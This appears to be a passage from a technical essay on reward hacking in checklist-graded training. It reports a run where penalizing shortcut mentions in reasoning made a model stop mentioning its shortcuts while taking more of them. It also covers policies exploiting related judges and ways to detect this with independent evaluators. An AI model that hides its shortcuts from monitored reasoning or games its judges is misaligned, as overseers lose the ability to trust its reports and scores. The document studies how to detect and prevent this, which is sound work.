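Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

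The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but the model could also avoid it by not mentioning the shortcuts it took. Giving the penalty more weight would have increased the reward for leaving them out too. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why.

### What a change of weights can repair

Changing the weights can correct a wrong balance between criteria if the checklist includes them and the judge assesses them well. The failed attempt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't rule this out, because the new weights were too small to stop a response from making up for a missed critical criterion by meeting ordinary ones. When the critical criterion has a weight of 3, meeting three ordinary criteria is enough. To prevent this entirely on a checklist of 30 criteria, the critical one would need more weight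 than the other 29 combined.

Weighting a criterion heavily helps only if the judge notices when a response fails it. On a list of 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 3.3 points out of 100, but deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points on average. In many cases, then, either no criterion covered the recommendation or the judge gave credit for it anyway, and changing the weights can't fix either problem.

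Weights can't make up for missing criteria either. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the criteria that penalize faults, or adding new criteria, but they tested neither. Increasing the weights would help only with faults the criteria already list.

A weight also cannot separate quality from bias within one score. Doing so requires a separate measurement of the bias, as in ArmoRM's correction for length.

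Automatic weights can make hacking worse. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Late in training, the stronger judge gave it an average score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged weights. They suspect that the criteria on which answers still differ include those the policy is learning to exploit. The difference is small and comes from one run per method, but it is reason to check any scheme that raises weights on scores that still vary.

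### Evaluators that training never used

Tests of how far the weights control the result need an evaluator that training didn't use, because the training score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the evaluator. A model related to the training judge is a poor choice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the training judge's family with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, and the share of the clinicians' criteria on which this happened rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards.

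A different judge with the same checklist isn't enough either, since Mahmoud and colleagues' checkers rated the trained medical model favorably until the checklist was removed. The final test therefore needs criteria that training didn't reward, or a plain comparison of the answers. It also needs more than one judge, because the two judges in the science comparison reached opposite conclusions. Human experts are the best check on such a disagreement, although they can share the judges' preferences, as ChatGPT's users did when they rewarded answers that agreed with them.

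A strong judge is too expensive to score every answer in training but can score a few hundred every 20 or 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the checklist in the prompt, sample answers from the policy, and compare the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with and without the checklist. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the checklist as it would with it. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The signal can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't show which quality has gone wrong.

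To test the weights, a developer should have the independent evaluator score each quality separately at every setting. If the developer also uses the independent evaluator's scores to choose the weights or the stopping point, the final test should use a different evaluator, because the chosen model may have scored best partly because of that first independent evaluator's mistakes.
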